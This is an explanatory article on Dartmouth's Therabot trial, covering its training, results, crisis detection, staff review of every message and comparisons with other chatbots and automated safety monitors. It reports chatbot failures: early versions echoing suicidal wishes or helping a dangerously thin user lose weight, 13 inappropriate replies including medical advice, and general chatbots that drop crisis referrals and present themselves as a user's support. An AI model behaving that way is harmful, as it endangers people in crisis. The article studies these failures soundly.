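# Nicholas Jacobson on crisis handling and clinician oversight in AI therapy chatbots

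## Jacobson, Therabot and the trial

Nicholas Jacobson is a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. His laboratory built Therabot, a text-based generative AI chatbot intended to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders. A language model composes each reply instead of using prewritten ones. In March 2025 Jacobson's team published the first randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot as a treatment for mental illness. Therabot users improved more than people waiting for access. Staff read the conversations during the trial and contacted users who seemed to be at risk. Jacobson argues that therapy chatbots need human supervision for now, but he has opposed a New Hampshire bill whose review requirements he called impractical.

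Jacobson is the trial's senior author and an associate professor of biomedical data science and psychiatry at Dartmouth's medical school. The first author is Michael Heinz, an assistant professor there and a practicing psychiatrist at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center. The two have worked on Therabot since 2019. They have also founded a company, Therabot Labs, to eventually bring it into use, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Both therefore now have a commercial interest in how the results are interpreted. Valley News (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, the chatbot existed only within approved research studies. Unrelated products on the market use the same name.

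### Why they turned to chatbots

Jacobson's interest began in graduate school, when he saw that clinics had waiting lists because far more people asked for therapy than their therapists could treat, he recalled in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the *What's Your Problem?* podcast. He had written code since childhood, and in 2015 he released Mood Triggers, a phone app that tracked its users' mood, sleep and activity. About 50,000 people installed it within a year, which was more than he could have helped in a career as a psychologist. He no longer sees patients.

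Estimates of the provider shortage vary widely. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, Jacobson says the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) gives one clinician for every 340 people, while The Mental Health Evolution Podcast's *What Research Actually Shows About AI Therapy with Dr. Nick Jacobson* gives about 35 providers per 100,000 people in even the best-supplied areas. These figures presumably count different professions. But if one person in three has a mental health disorder in a given year, as the podcast also states, even one clinician for every 340 people would mean more than a hundred potential patients each.

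Therapy chatbots are older than language models, and Jacobson had worked for years on the earlier, rule-based kind. A rule-based chatbot works much like a phone menu. The designer writes every reply and every route between replies, and the program picks a route by matching keywords or offering fixed choices. It can only say what its designer wrote, which makes it predictable. It is also frustrating, because people don't raise their problems in the order the designer expected. For instance, someone may drink to get through parties, and separate modules on alcohol and social anxiety serve that person badly.

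A generative chatbot can respond to whatever such a person writes. The model builds its reply piece by piece, based on what the user has written and on patterns learned from its training text. Nobody can check every possible reply beforehand, because no list of them exists. Developers can make particular replies more or less likely and test the model on many messages, but a user may always type something that nobody tested. Heinz told Dartmouth that the feature that makes the technology effective also makes it risky: "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back."

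### How the team trained Therabot

The first two versions failed badly. In 2019 the team trained a model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online forums where people with mental health problems support one another. This was a reasonable start because studies of cancer survivors and others had found that such forums help their members. But when the researchers typed that they felt depressed and asked what to do, the model generated a reply like a fellow sufferer's, about hardly being able to get out of bed and wanting its life to be over.

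For the second version, the team used thousands of psychotherapy training videos. The same question now got the reply "Mm hmm", which may be a good response from a therapist in a consulting room but is useless as a text message. Within about five exchanges, the model would usually trace the user's problems to a parent, even though the user had not mentioned one. Clinicians on the project judged about one reply in ten to be acceptable.

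Jacobson concluded from both failures that the models had copied their training text faithfully, but that the text was wrong for the purpose. The team therefore wrote its own. Members went chapter by chapter through the manuals that therapists follow in clinical trials and picked out the techniques that would work in a chat window. Most came from cognitive behavioral therapy, which treats symptoms by changing habits of thought and behavior. The team members then invented patients and wrote both sides of the conversation. A second member reviewed each dialogue before it went into the training data. More than 100 people put over 100,000 hours into the project.

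Accounts differ on how expert these writers were. Jacobson told the podcast Depresh Mode that experts wrote the dialogues and other experts checked them. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes an expert team that included a board-certified psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. The trial's registration credits research assistants, and Jacobson has also said that postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates wrote the dialogues. These accounts are compatible if "expert" refers to the manuals and the supervision rather than every writer's credentials.

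The new data worked much better. About six months before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the team rated about nine in ten replies as what it wanted. It spent most of the next two years trying to provoke the harmful answers that remained. Models without special training tend to help anyone who asks to lose weight, even a user who is dangerously thin, and earlier versions of Therabot did too. Testers also argued with the model about whether a suffering person should be free to end their life. Whenever a reply fell short, the team wrote new dialogues to cover the gap, and it continued until it stopped finding gaps. This is a sensible way to find faults, but testers can only find the ones they think to look for.

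Accounts differ on whether the team trained its model from scratch. Jacobson told Stephanie Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the trial used two existing open models, Falcon and Llama 2, which his group had fine-tuned. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, changing its internal settings and therefore how it responds. He said most people who use AI for therapy just instruct a general chatbot to act as a therapist, which leaves the model unchanged. Valley News, however, paraphrasing Heinz, reported that the team trained its own model from scratch.

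Jacobson's account is correct for the version in the trial. The published paper cites the reports that introduced Falcon and Llama 2, and a method for fine-tuning large models on modest hardware. The newspaper may have confused the model with its training dialogues, which the team did write "from scratch", as Jacobson puts it. Heinz may also have meant a later version, since the article does not specify one. The team replaces the underlying models as better ones appear. Jacobson expects the behavior to stay similar because the training dialogues stay the same. This is plausible, but the 2024 trial tested only the models in use at the time.

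### The trial

The study began on 11 March 2024 and ended on 30 August, according to the registry entry in BiotechHunter's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults across the United States through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and used online questionnaires to sort them into three groups: major depressive disorder, generalized anxiety disorder, and high risk of a feeding or eating disorder. Entry depended on self-reported symptoms, although Dartmouth's announcements describe the participants as diagnosed.

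The researchers then randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot and 104 to a waitlist control, a comparison group that gets the treatment only after the study period. For the first four weeks, the app prompted its users once a day to start a conversation, and they could also write to it whenever they liked. For the next four weeks, they kept the app but received no prompts. Everyone filled in symptom questionnaires at the start, at four weeks and at eight.

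The trial excluded some of the people at greatest risk. Its registration, as copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, rules out individuals "currently being treated for active suicidality", bipolar disorder (the condition in which mania typically occurs) or active psychosis. The team measured suicidality with a standard questionnaire, the Columbia scale. Read literally, the rule means that someone with suicidal thoughts who was not being treated for them might still have enrolled. Some participants did express suicidal ideation to Therabot, which had an emergency module for such moments. But the symptom results cannot be applied to people in an acute suicidal crisis, and they don't show how the chatbot would affect someone who is manic or psychotic.

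### What users gained

Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average and symptoms of anxiety by 31%. In the eating disorder group, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. Most news reports carried these figures. They measure users' change from the start of the study, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot.

The comparison with the waitlist is more informative. Psychiatric News reports it for depression, measured on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had dropped by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waitlist group. People on the waitlist therefore got more than two-fifths of the improvement without the chatbot, and the 3.5-point difference can be attributed to having access to Therabot. That is still a substantial benefit, particularly as Jacobson described the average participant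 in the depression group as moderately to severely depressed. The advantage over the waitlist was statistically significant in all three groups at both four and eight weeks.

About 95% of people with access to the app tried it, and they sent an average of 260 messages over roughly six hours, which Jacobson equates to eight therapy sessions. He called this level of use unheard of for a digital treatment. Many wrote in the middle of the night when they could not sleep.

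Users' attachment to the chatbot surprised him more. The researchers gave users a standard questionnaire on the "therapeutic alliance", which covers the patient's trust in the therapist and their sense of working toward shared goals. The ratings were close to those that outpatients typically give human therapists. Some users nicknamed the chatbot Thera or wrote just to check in, and several declared their love for it. The team had trained Therabot to ask what made the person feel that way and never to return the affection. But when asked directly how much it resembled a real therapist, users gave it only 4.9 out of 7.

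Jacobson regards this bond as necessary because the alliance is among the best predictors of whether psychotherapy works. But Heinz told Valley News that some users were disappointed when the trial ended, and his team now plans a formal hand-off at the end of each study. In the same article, Dominic Candido, a psychologist not involved in the project, worried that users could become dependent on a tool that is available 24 hours a day. He deliberately keeps himself less available to his own patients. Jacobson saw no sign of problematic use in the trial, but eight weeks was too short to settle whether users would become dependent.

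### What a waitlist cannot show

A waitlist group is a good way to remove one kind of error. People tend to join a study when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later whatever they did. Researchers can measure that improvement in the waitlist group and subtract it.

The trial cannot show why the Therabot group did better. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, made this objection in The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. He pointed out that with this design, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, would have done as much. Participants also knew whether they had the app and rated their own symptoms, so some of the difference may reflect hope among those who had it and disappointment among those who didn't. People who expect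 treatment in eight weeks may also put off looking for help elsewhere, which would exaggerate the chatbot's advantage. Jacobson told Depresh Mode that they were free to look, so the comparison was with ordinary life and not strictly with no treatment.

Jacobson defends the comparison as "reasonable enough" because most people with these conditions receive no treatment, and he says a first trial should establish whether having the chatbot is better than not having it. The comparison seems right for testing whether Therabot could help people who have nothing else. It does not support his stronger statement that the results match "gold-standard" therapy. For that, he compares the size of the effect in this trial with the effects in other trials, which had different patients and often ran for about 16 weeks. No participant in the Therabot study was assigned to a human therapist, and Jacobson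 wants a later trial to compare the chatbot with human therapists directly.

Answering Torous's question about ChatGPT requires a different kind of control, an active one, in which the second group also gets something to use. Other researchers have begun to try this. The pilot study *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a chatbot trained in a brief form of therapy with an untrained one built on ChatGPT-4o, while a third group only filled in questionnaires. Its participants were not patients and were not seeking treatment, so it cannot answer the question for people as unwell as those in the Therabot trial.

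## What happened when a user wrote about suicide

Some participants wrote to Therabot about suicidal thoughts during the trial. These messages were among the reasons for the 15 safety interventions listed in Awesome Capital's (2025) summary of the results. The team had prepared for such messages by building a crisis classification model, software that estimates from a user's messages whether that person is at risk. In *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Hepburn reproduced the key message from a sample conversation that shows how the system works. In it, a user feels totally overwhelmed and begins to "get thoughts of not wanting to be here."

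### From the message to a phone call

The message doesn't mention suicide or death, so a filter that looked for those words would miss it. But Therabot's crisis classification model flagged it as high-risk suicidal ideation, which triggered two responses at once.

The first was the emergency module. A red button began to flash in the app, offering three choices: call 911, the US emergency number; call 988, the national suicide and crisis line; or text Crisis Text Line. One tap connected the user to any of them, but the user could also ignore the button and keep typing.

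The system also paged the research team. When this happens, a staff member calls or texts the user to assess how serious the danger is and, if necessary, connects them to more intensive care. Jacobson told Hepburn that researchers would do much the same in any study where a participant might be at risk. He did not describe the questions his staff ask, but *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a similar protocol for a wellness chatbot called Sona. After an alert, Sona's clinicians telephone the user and ask four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the user answers yes to any of them, the clinician also asks whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves right now. The clinician then does a longer assessment and, if needed, helps the person write a safety plan.

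Meanwhile, Therabot keeps talking to the user. It composes a reply that acknowledges what the person has said, rather than showing a fixed warning. The team wrote crisis conversations into its training data.

The button and the page to staff both depend on the crisis classification model. If it misses a message, the button doesn't appear and staff aren't paged, although the chatbot may still respond sensibly because of its training. In the trial, staff were also reading every message, which provided a further safeguard.

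### Thoughts of death and intent to act

The software checks for suicide risk, self-harm, and aggression, including threats to kill someone. It also checks for substance use and eating disorder behavior that could put a person at imminent clinical risk. The eating disorder check was especially relevant because the trial included a group with eating disorders.

These dangers may call for different responses. In February 2026 Jacobson commented on whether AI companies should have to contact the police about potentially violent users. He preferred more clinical oversight, with clinicians managing the risk "rather than trying to hand them off to external parties," according to Geisel School of Medicine's *When Should AI Chatbots Call the Cops?* (2026). Therabot's button does offer 911, but the user decides whether to press it.

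Within each category, the software also estimates how clearly the person intends to act. This matters because thoughts of death are common among people with psychiatric conditions, and many who have them do not intend to act. The Columbia scale, which the trial used to measure suicidality, makes a similar distinction. Its lowest level is a wish to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up, and the next is a general thought of killing oneself. At the top two levels, the person has some intention of acting, with or without a specific plan.

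The sample message seems closest to the lowest level, if it is about suicide at all. Someone who does not want to "be here" may wish to die, or may just want to leave a stressful job. A therapist would ask, and would also notice how the person looked and sounded. Dominic Candido, the outside psychologist who spoke to Valley News, pointed out that an app has only the words. General-purpose chatbots also do badly with ambiguous cases. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that they systematically misjudged intermediate levels of risk.

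### Missed cases and false alarms

Jacobson acknowledges that the system sometimes raises an alarm when nobody is in crisis. He told Hepburn that such users may mention death without planning to act on it. He has also said that the classifiers worked very well, but no figures appear to be public for the share of dangerous messages they detected or the share of harmless ones they flagged.

An example with invented figures shows why both numbers matter. Suppose users send 27,000 messages, close to what 106 people would send at the trial's average of 260 each, and 50 of those messages are high-risk. If the software detects 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it catches 45 dangerous messages, misses 5 and raises about 270 false alarms.

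Software like this would judge 99% of messages correctly, but six out of seven alarms would be false because harmless messages outnumber dangerous ones by more than 500 to one, so even a small error rate produces many mistakes. The team could make the software more sensitive, but this would usually add false alarms. If it caught 49 of the 50 dangerous messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, staff would face about 1,350 false alarms. Missing five messages would not necessarily mean missing five people, because someone in crisis will often send more than one.

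A missed crisis is much worse than an unnecessary phone call. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested a scoring guide for chatbot safety that rates a failure to recognize possible suicide risk as having high potential for harm and a false alarm as having low potential. It therefore makes sense to accept many false alarms as long as staff can deal with them. In the first version of the example, staff would get about two alarms a day over the trial's five and a half months, which a research team could manage.

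The calls have some drawbacks for users too. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven Sona users, and several were surprised that a real person had contacted them, even though the app had told them this might happen. They generally appreciated the contact. But the researchers interviewed only people the clinicians had reached, and those who ignored the calls may have felt differently.

Results from other chatbots suggest what such software can do. Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's classifier on conversations that clinical experts had labeled. It flagged all 58 that involved active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged only 2 of 309 others. These results are excellent, but none of the 309 contained signs of danger serious enough for an alert, so the test left out many of the borderline cases that cause the most trouble.

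Real conversations seem to be harder. Slingshot, the company behind a therapy chatbot called Ash, used a language model to search 20,000 of Ash's conversations for high risk of suicide or self-harm, according to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety*. The search found 800. Ash's own classifier had already flagged 456 of them, and clinicians who reviewed the rest found another 80 that were high-risk. If all 456 were genuine, the classifier had caught about 85% of the dangerous conversations. Ash still responded appropriately in at least some of the conversations the classifier missed. These figures don't measure the accuracy of Therabot's software, but they suggest that the 90% in the example is not too pessimistic.

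Even a correct alert rarely means that someone is about to attempt suicide. In the second phase of the Sona study, clinicians completed 71 assessments after alerts. In 30, the person answered no to all four initial questions. In another 40, the person reported recent thoughts or a past attempt but no suicidal thoughts at that moment. Only one person was having suicidal thoughts during the assessment. Most of these alerts came from a questionnaire, so the proportions may differ for a system that monitors conversations, like Therabot's.

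### Why Therabot kept talking

Many companies have programmed their chatbots to stop a conversation when a user mentions suicide. Jacobson's team decided against this. Therabot keeps responding even if the user refuses further care and doesn't pick up when staff call. Jacobson explains that some people in crisis will refuse every other kind of help, and he does not want to take away "something they're already willing to engage with." He thinks shutting down the conversation could lead to serious harm.

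The Sona study supports the first part of this argument. In its first phase, 81 people reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. Clinicians began calling after 11 minutes on average, but reached only 25 of them. Of the 56 they never reached, 48 later had at least one more conversation with the chatbot. In the second phase, clinicians also sent text messages and reached 42% of the people who had triggered an alert. More than half of those they could not reach kept using the chatbot. So some people won't answer a clinician but will talk to a chatbot. But as Glasner and colleagues note, their continued use of the app does not show that they were safe.

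The one Sona user who was having suicidal thoughts during an assessment illustrates both points. Clinicians could not reach this person by phone, email or text message, so for a month nobody could assess the risk. The user then triggered another alert, ignored the call but answered a text, and described concrete plans. The clinician asked the county crisis service to check on the user. The service arranged a visit by local police, and the user told the officers that they did not intend to kill themselves. The clinicians got a second chance because the user was still in the study and answering its questionnaires.

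One of the two main objections to keeping the conversation going is that the chatbot may reply badly. A generative model could agree that a situation is hopeless or miss a sign that the person has made a plan. A longer conversation allows more chances for such mistakes. Therabot's training on crisis conversations should make them less likely but cannot rule them out.

The other objection is that talking to a chatbot may delay human care. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025, had confided in ChatGPT for months but had not told her parents, best friend or therapist that she was suicidal, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT did recommend the 988 crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people, but nobody can know whether she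 would have done so without it. Still, her case shows that someone can describe a crisis at length to a chatbot while the people who could help remain unaware. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

Therabot's users had clinicians on call. Continuing the conversation therefore seems the better choice, because ending it would not bring a clinician any sooner. The argument for continuing is weaker when no clinicians are on call, because perhaps nobody else knows the user is in danger.

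The trial cannot settle the question. Everyone assigned to Therabot had the version that keeps talking, so researchers could not compare it with one that stops. Staff were also contacting people at risk, and there were too few crises to measure rare harms. Cutting off suicidal users at random would be hard to justify, but researchers could compare different ways of continuing the conversation and count how many people then accept human help.

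### How general-purpose chatbots respond

In June 2025 Hepburn typed the sample message into several other chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude gave crisis resources and asked a follow-up question, while Gemini and Copilot gave resources without inviting the user to say more. Character.AI, which offers AI companions, did not show its crisis notice. This was an informal test, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

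*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run in September 2026, of 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then kept declining outside help until the chatbot stopped recommending it or the user had declined ten times. In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply.

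After the user first refused help, the chatbots differed widely in how they responded. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through nearly all ten refusals, but asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies during that phase. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation after one refusal, yet asked about safety every time. The researchers tested two versions of five of the chatbots, and in each case the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. The chatbots that stopped sooner also more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, which is worrying if it makes people less likely to turn to anyone else. The researchers used the models without the extra instructions and safety features that consumer apps may add, so the apps may behave differently.

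Their simulated users were also fairly direct. Chatbots can still mishandle less obvious cases. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a study in which OpenAI's health chatbot sometimes showed crisis alerts in lower-risk scenarios but not in certain higher-risk ones.

Most general-purpose chatbots therefore now keep talking, as Therabot does. But they have to put the referral into the conversation, where repeating it can annoy the user and dropping it can leave them without help. Therabot's button puts the crisis numbers elsewhere on the screen, which leaves the chatbot free to respond to the person. The call from staff can also address whatever is stopping the user from seeking help. The other chatbots asked about this in only 2% of the 8,818 replies in which they urged a reluctant user to seek help.

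## How staff reviewed every message and what they found

During the trial, staff monitored every user message and every Therabot reply in what Jacobson calls near real time, rather than waiting for the crisis software to raise an alarm. He told Depresh Mode that in the first half of the trial he read nearly every message himself, almost as it arrived, and didn't get much sleep.

Staff read Therabot's replies only after users had received them, so they could not stop a bad reply from being sent. If a reply was inappropriate, the team contacted the user to correct it. Users could also report errors, according to Hepburn. But if the chatbot told someone at two in the morning to stop taking a medication, that person might act on the advice before the team contacted them. There appear to be no public figures on how long corrections took.

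Staff could have avoided this problem by approving each reply before the user saw it, but users would then have had to wait for a staff member every time they wrote. It would also have changed what the trial was testing, because users would have received only replies that a human had approved.

### Who did the reading

Accounts differ on who reviewed the messages. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of 21 studies, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) wrote that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies. Hepburn describes a mix of trained clinicians and researchers. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the National Elf Service's detailed summary of the trial paper, refers only to "trained personnel."

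The broader descriptions are probably right. Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, read most of the messages in the first half. There seems to be no public breakdown of how much clinicians and other staff each read in the second half, so the evidence doesn't show that clinicians supervised everything.

This matters because some of the decisions require clinical judgment. A research assistant can learn to spot a reply that recommends a drug, but it is harder to tell whether a sympathetic reply is reinforcing someone's eating disorder or whether an ambiguous remark about death warrants a phone call.

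### Fifteen safety concerns and thirteen corrections

Besides the 15 interventions over safety concerns, staff contacted users 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. These counts come from a summary by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth center where Jacobson has his laboratory. The summary's only example of an inappropriate reply is medical advice.

Staff intervened 28 times, or about once per thousand user messages. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, with a range of 1 to 1,557. That comes to about 27,600 messages if the average covers all 106 people assigned to Therabot, or about 26,000 if it covers only the 95% who tried the app. Assuming Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000.

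That rate is very low, but it isn't directly comparable with the figure from 2022, when the developers were satisfied with nine replies in ten. They were judging whether each reply was what they wanted, whereas the trial counted only replies that led staff to contact the user. Replies that were just dull or irrelevant presumably weren't counted. Reviewers may also have missed some bad replies, particularly in long conversations.

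The counts don't show how many people were involved either, since one user could account for several interventions. If each safety concern was about a different person, staff intervened for 14% of the people assigned to Therabot. That would be a large share for a trial that excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality.

Public accounts of the trial give these totals without describing the individual cases. They don't report how serious each concern was, what staff did about it, how the user fared afterwards or whether anyone acted on the medical advice. Perhaps the most useful missing detail is how staff found each problem. If the crisis classification model had already flagged all 15 safety concerns, reading everything else added little to users' safety in a crisis. But if staff found several of them only by reading, a later trial that relied on the software would miss cases like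 these.

### Whether anyone was harmed

An adverse event in a clinical trial is any unwanted medical occurrence, whether or not the treatment caused it. Later papers disagree about whether the Therabot trial had any. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another therapy chatbot, states that Heinz and colleagues noted none, but Olisaeloka and colleagues treat the inappropriate medical advice as an adverse event.

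Both readings are possible because the field has no agreed definition of an adverse event. None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed defined the term for generative chatbots. Bad medical advice is a fault in the chatbot's reply, but it doesn't hurt a user who ignores it. It seems better to report separate counts of faulty replies and harm to users.

There is less disagreement about serious harm. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review that includes the Therabot trial, found no study that reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot. But it also found that many studies reported adverse events inconsistently or not at all.

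Even if no Therabot user suffered serious harm, 106 people are too few to show that such harm is rare. If each user had a 2.8% chance of being seriously harmed, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 106 escaped harm. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three, which says that the chance of no harm among *n* users falls to 5% when each user's risk is about 3/*n*.

So a chatbot that seriously harmed one user in 35 would still have roughly a 5% chance of getting through this trial without seriously harming anyone. At that rate, it would seriously harm about 28,000 people in a million. The true rate may well be far lower, because 2.8% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take a trial of about 30,000 users with no serious harm.

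This limit applies only to Therabot with staff watching. When staff called a suicidal user, they may have prevented an attempt, or the user might have been safe anyway. The trial can't show which, because it had no group that used the chatbot unsupervised. For the same reason, it can't show whether staff prevented harm by correcting the medical advice users received.

The trial gives some evidence of how Therabot would reply without supervision. Staff did not filter its replies, so it would probably have made much the same mistakes with nobody watching. Supervision changed what happened after each mistake.

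### The cost of reading everything

Reading the messages may not have taken long. If Therabot wrote one reply to each user message, staff had about 55,000 messages to read. At ten seconds each, that would take about 150 hours, or less than an hour a day over the trial's five and a half months. It was probably harder to have someone ready to respond, since messages came in at all hours.

Under these assumptions, each user required almost an hour and a half of reading. A reader could therefore cover roughly four times as many people as a therapist who spent six hours in sessions with each person, the average user's time with the chatbot. Full review would take much less labor than ordinary therapy but would still need a large workforce.

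A million people using Therabot this heavily would generate about 1.4 million hours of reading. That would take about 9,000 full-time readers if the use fell within four weeks, or about half as many if it were spread over eight. The trial's usage figures may cover the longer period, because at least one participant used the app on 60 different days. Neither estimate includes phone calls, training or quiet hours on the night shift.

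Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that manually reviewing every interaction is unlikely to scale. They suggest that software should sort the conversations and send the riskier ones to people, as Jacobson plans to do in later trials.

### Trials that used less human review

Olisaeloka and colleagues judged Therabot's human oversight the most rigorous among the 21 studies they reviewed. Most of the others reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot. A few came close to Therabot's approach, including a study of VCounselor, a chatbot that trained counselors supervised in real time. Outside that review, the French health insurer Alan requires a physician to rate each reply from its medical chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026).

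Having clinicians read only what software flags takes less work. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tried this with 125 adults over two weeks. The software, which the researchers had set to be highly sensitive, monitored the conversations for signs of harm to the user, harm to others or harm from others.

Ten participants, or 8%, triggered an alert. A clinician reviewed each flagged transcript within two hours and decided that none required a phone call. Five alerts were for possible self-harm, but none of those users had expressed suicidal thoughts. Some had mentioned death in another context, such as a panic attack, and others had described risk factors, such as feeling like a burden.

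This was far less work than reading everything. The median participant had 157 exchanges with the chatbot, so the whole group probably had around 20,000, and clinicians had ten transcripts to review. But the study was an easy test for the software. The researchers had excluded anyone who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, so there may have been few or no real crises to find. Since the clinicians' job was to review flagged transcripts, a dangerous message that the software missed could also have gone unnoticed, whereas someone would have read it in the Therabot trial.

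Software can also check replies before they reach the user, which Therabot's reviewers could not do. Campellone, Flom and colleagues tested this approach in a two-week randomized trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, 2025). They gave 81 people a version with generative AI and 79 people a rule-based version.

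In the generative version, software screened every message users typed. If it detected language about harming oneself or others, it withheld the message from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. Other messages went to the model with instructions not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language. The system then checked the model's reply for harmful content and banned words before showing it to the user.

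After the trial, two members of the team reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies. They found no diagnoses, medical advice or other violations of the rules they had set, but they did find four undesirable replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth, sent to someone who had said only that they felt hungover, suggested that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories." There were no serious adverse events.

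The Woebot trial shows that automated checks on replies before they are sent are feasible, but not that they are safer than Therabot's training and human review. Therabot's staff had to correct 13 replies and Woebot's reviewers found no violations, but Woebot wrote far fewer replies. At Therabot's rate of about one correction per 2,000 replies, the reviewers would have expected only about one violation, so finding none could easily be luck. Woebot's conversations were also narrower, since the model worked inside a few set exercises.

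### Whether software can replace the readers

To replace most of the staff's reading of messages, software has to find both users in danger and faulty replies. Therabot has a crisis classification model for detecting users in danger, but software seems to be worse at finding faulty replies.

In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested ASTRA, a monitor that uses a language model to review whole conversations. Licensed clinicians wrote 100 imaginary therapy conversations, some with obvious problems and some with subtle ones. Human raters then labeled the problems, and the researchers compared ASTRA's labels with the raters' labels.

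ASTRA flagged every conversation where the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. But it caught only 74% of those where the chatbot responded badly to such signs, and 68% of those where the chatbot was rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate. A monitor that caught about 70% of the replies Therabot's staff corrected would have missed around four of the 13. This estimate is rough because ASTRA had no category for medical advice and the test conversations were invented.

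A related approach uses a language model as a judge to grade a chatbot's conversations against a scoring guide. Bentley and colleagues tested one such guide for chatbot safety, called VERA-MH. They simulated 90 conversations between general-purpose chatbots and imaginary users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human care. AI judges then rated the same conversations.

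The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The main AI judge agreed with the clinicians' majority view (0.81) about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77). It was less reliable on the most serious problems. Depending on the model, the AI judges caught 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm.

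Software may now perform better than these figures suggest, because companies have since released more capable models than those in either study. But VERA-MH grades simulated conversations after they end, and catching a problem during a conversation with a real person may be harder. Bentley and colleagues, who work for the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, write that it should not replace human oversight.

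Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. The three clinicians gave the same rating in only about three-quarters of cases. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between considering the chatbot's behavior best practice and seeing high potential for harm. A different group of reviewers might therefore have corrected more or fewer than 13 of Therabot's replies.

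## Jacobson's case for supervision now and less of it later

After the trial, Heinz warned that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health," according to Digital Health Insights' *Human-guided AI therapy bot can improve mental health care* (2025). A fully autonomous chatbot is one whose conversations nobody monitors or can step into. Heinz was worried about the wide range of dangerous situations such a chatbot might encounter.

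Jacobson told Depresh Mode in 2025 that "it would not be judicious to release this technology at this point" and that such tools need "heavy oversight." This is more cautious than Heinz's warning, because Jacobson thought the trial was too small to justify releasing the technology even with appropriate oversight.

### Why he held Therabot back

Jacobson's main reason for supervision was that too little was known about the safety and effectiveness of a brand-new technology, even after almost six years of work on Therabot. He sounded more confident in Geisel School of Medicine's *Are A.I. Therapy Chatbots Safe to Use*, where he calls the evidence for Therabot's effectiveness "strong." The trial provides much better evidence that Therabot helps people than that it rarely harms them.

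He was also worried about other companies' products. He said many developers take a general-purpose model, tell it to act as a therapist and build an app around it. Such a model has been trained on text from across the internet, including fiction in which therapists have affairs with their clients. He said the results are sometimes acceptable but often omit techniques known to work, and that these models are actively harmful at "pretty high rates," though he gave no figures. General-purpose models have since improved, and nearly all the models that Nepal and colleagues tested in September 2026 recommended outside help when a user first disclosed suicidal thoughts. But that test did not measure whether they provide good therapy.

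Jacobson also said that chatbots acting as therapists had contributed to suicides. That is hard to prove in any particular case, but developers can take precautions without waiting for proof.

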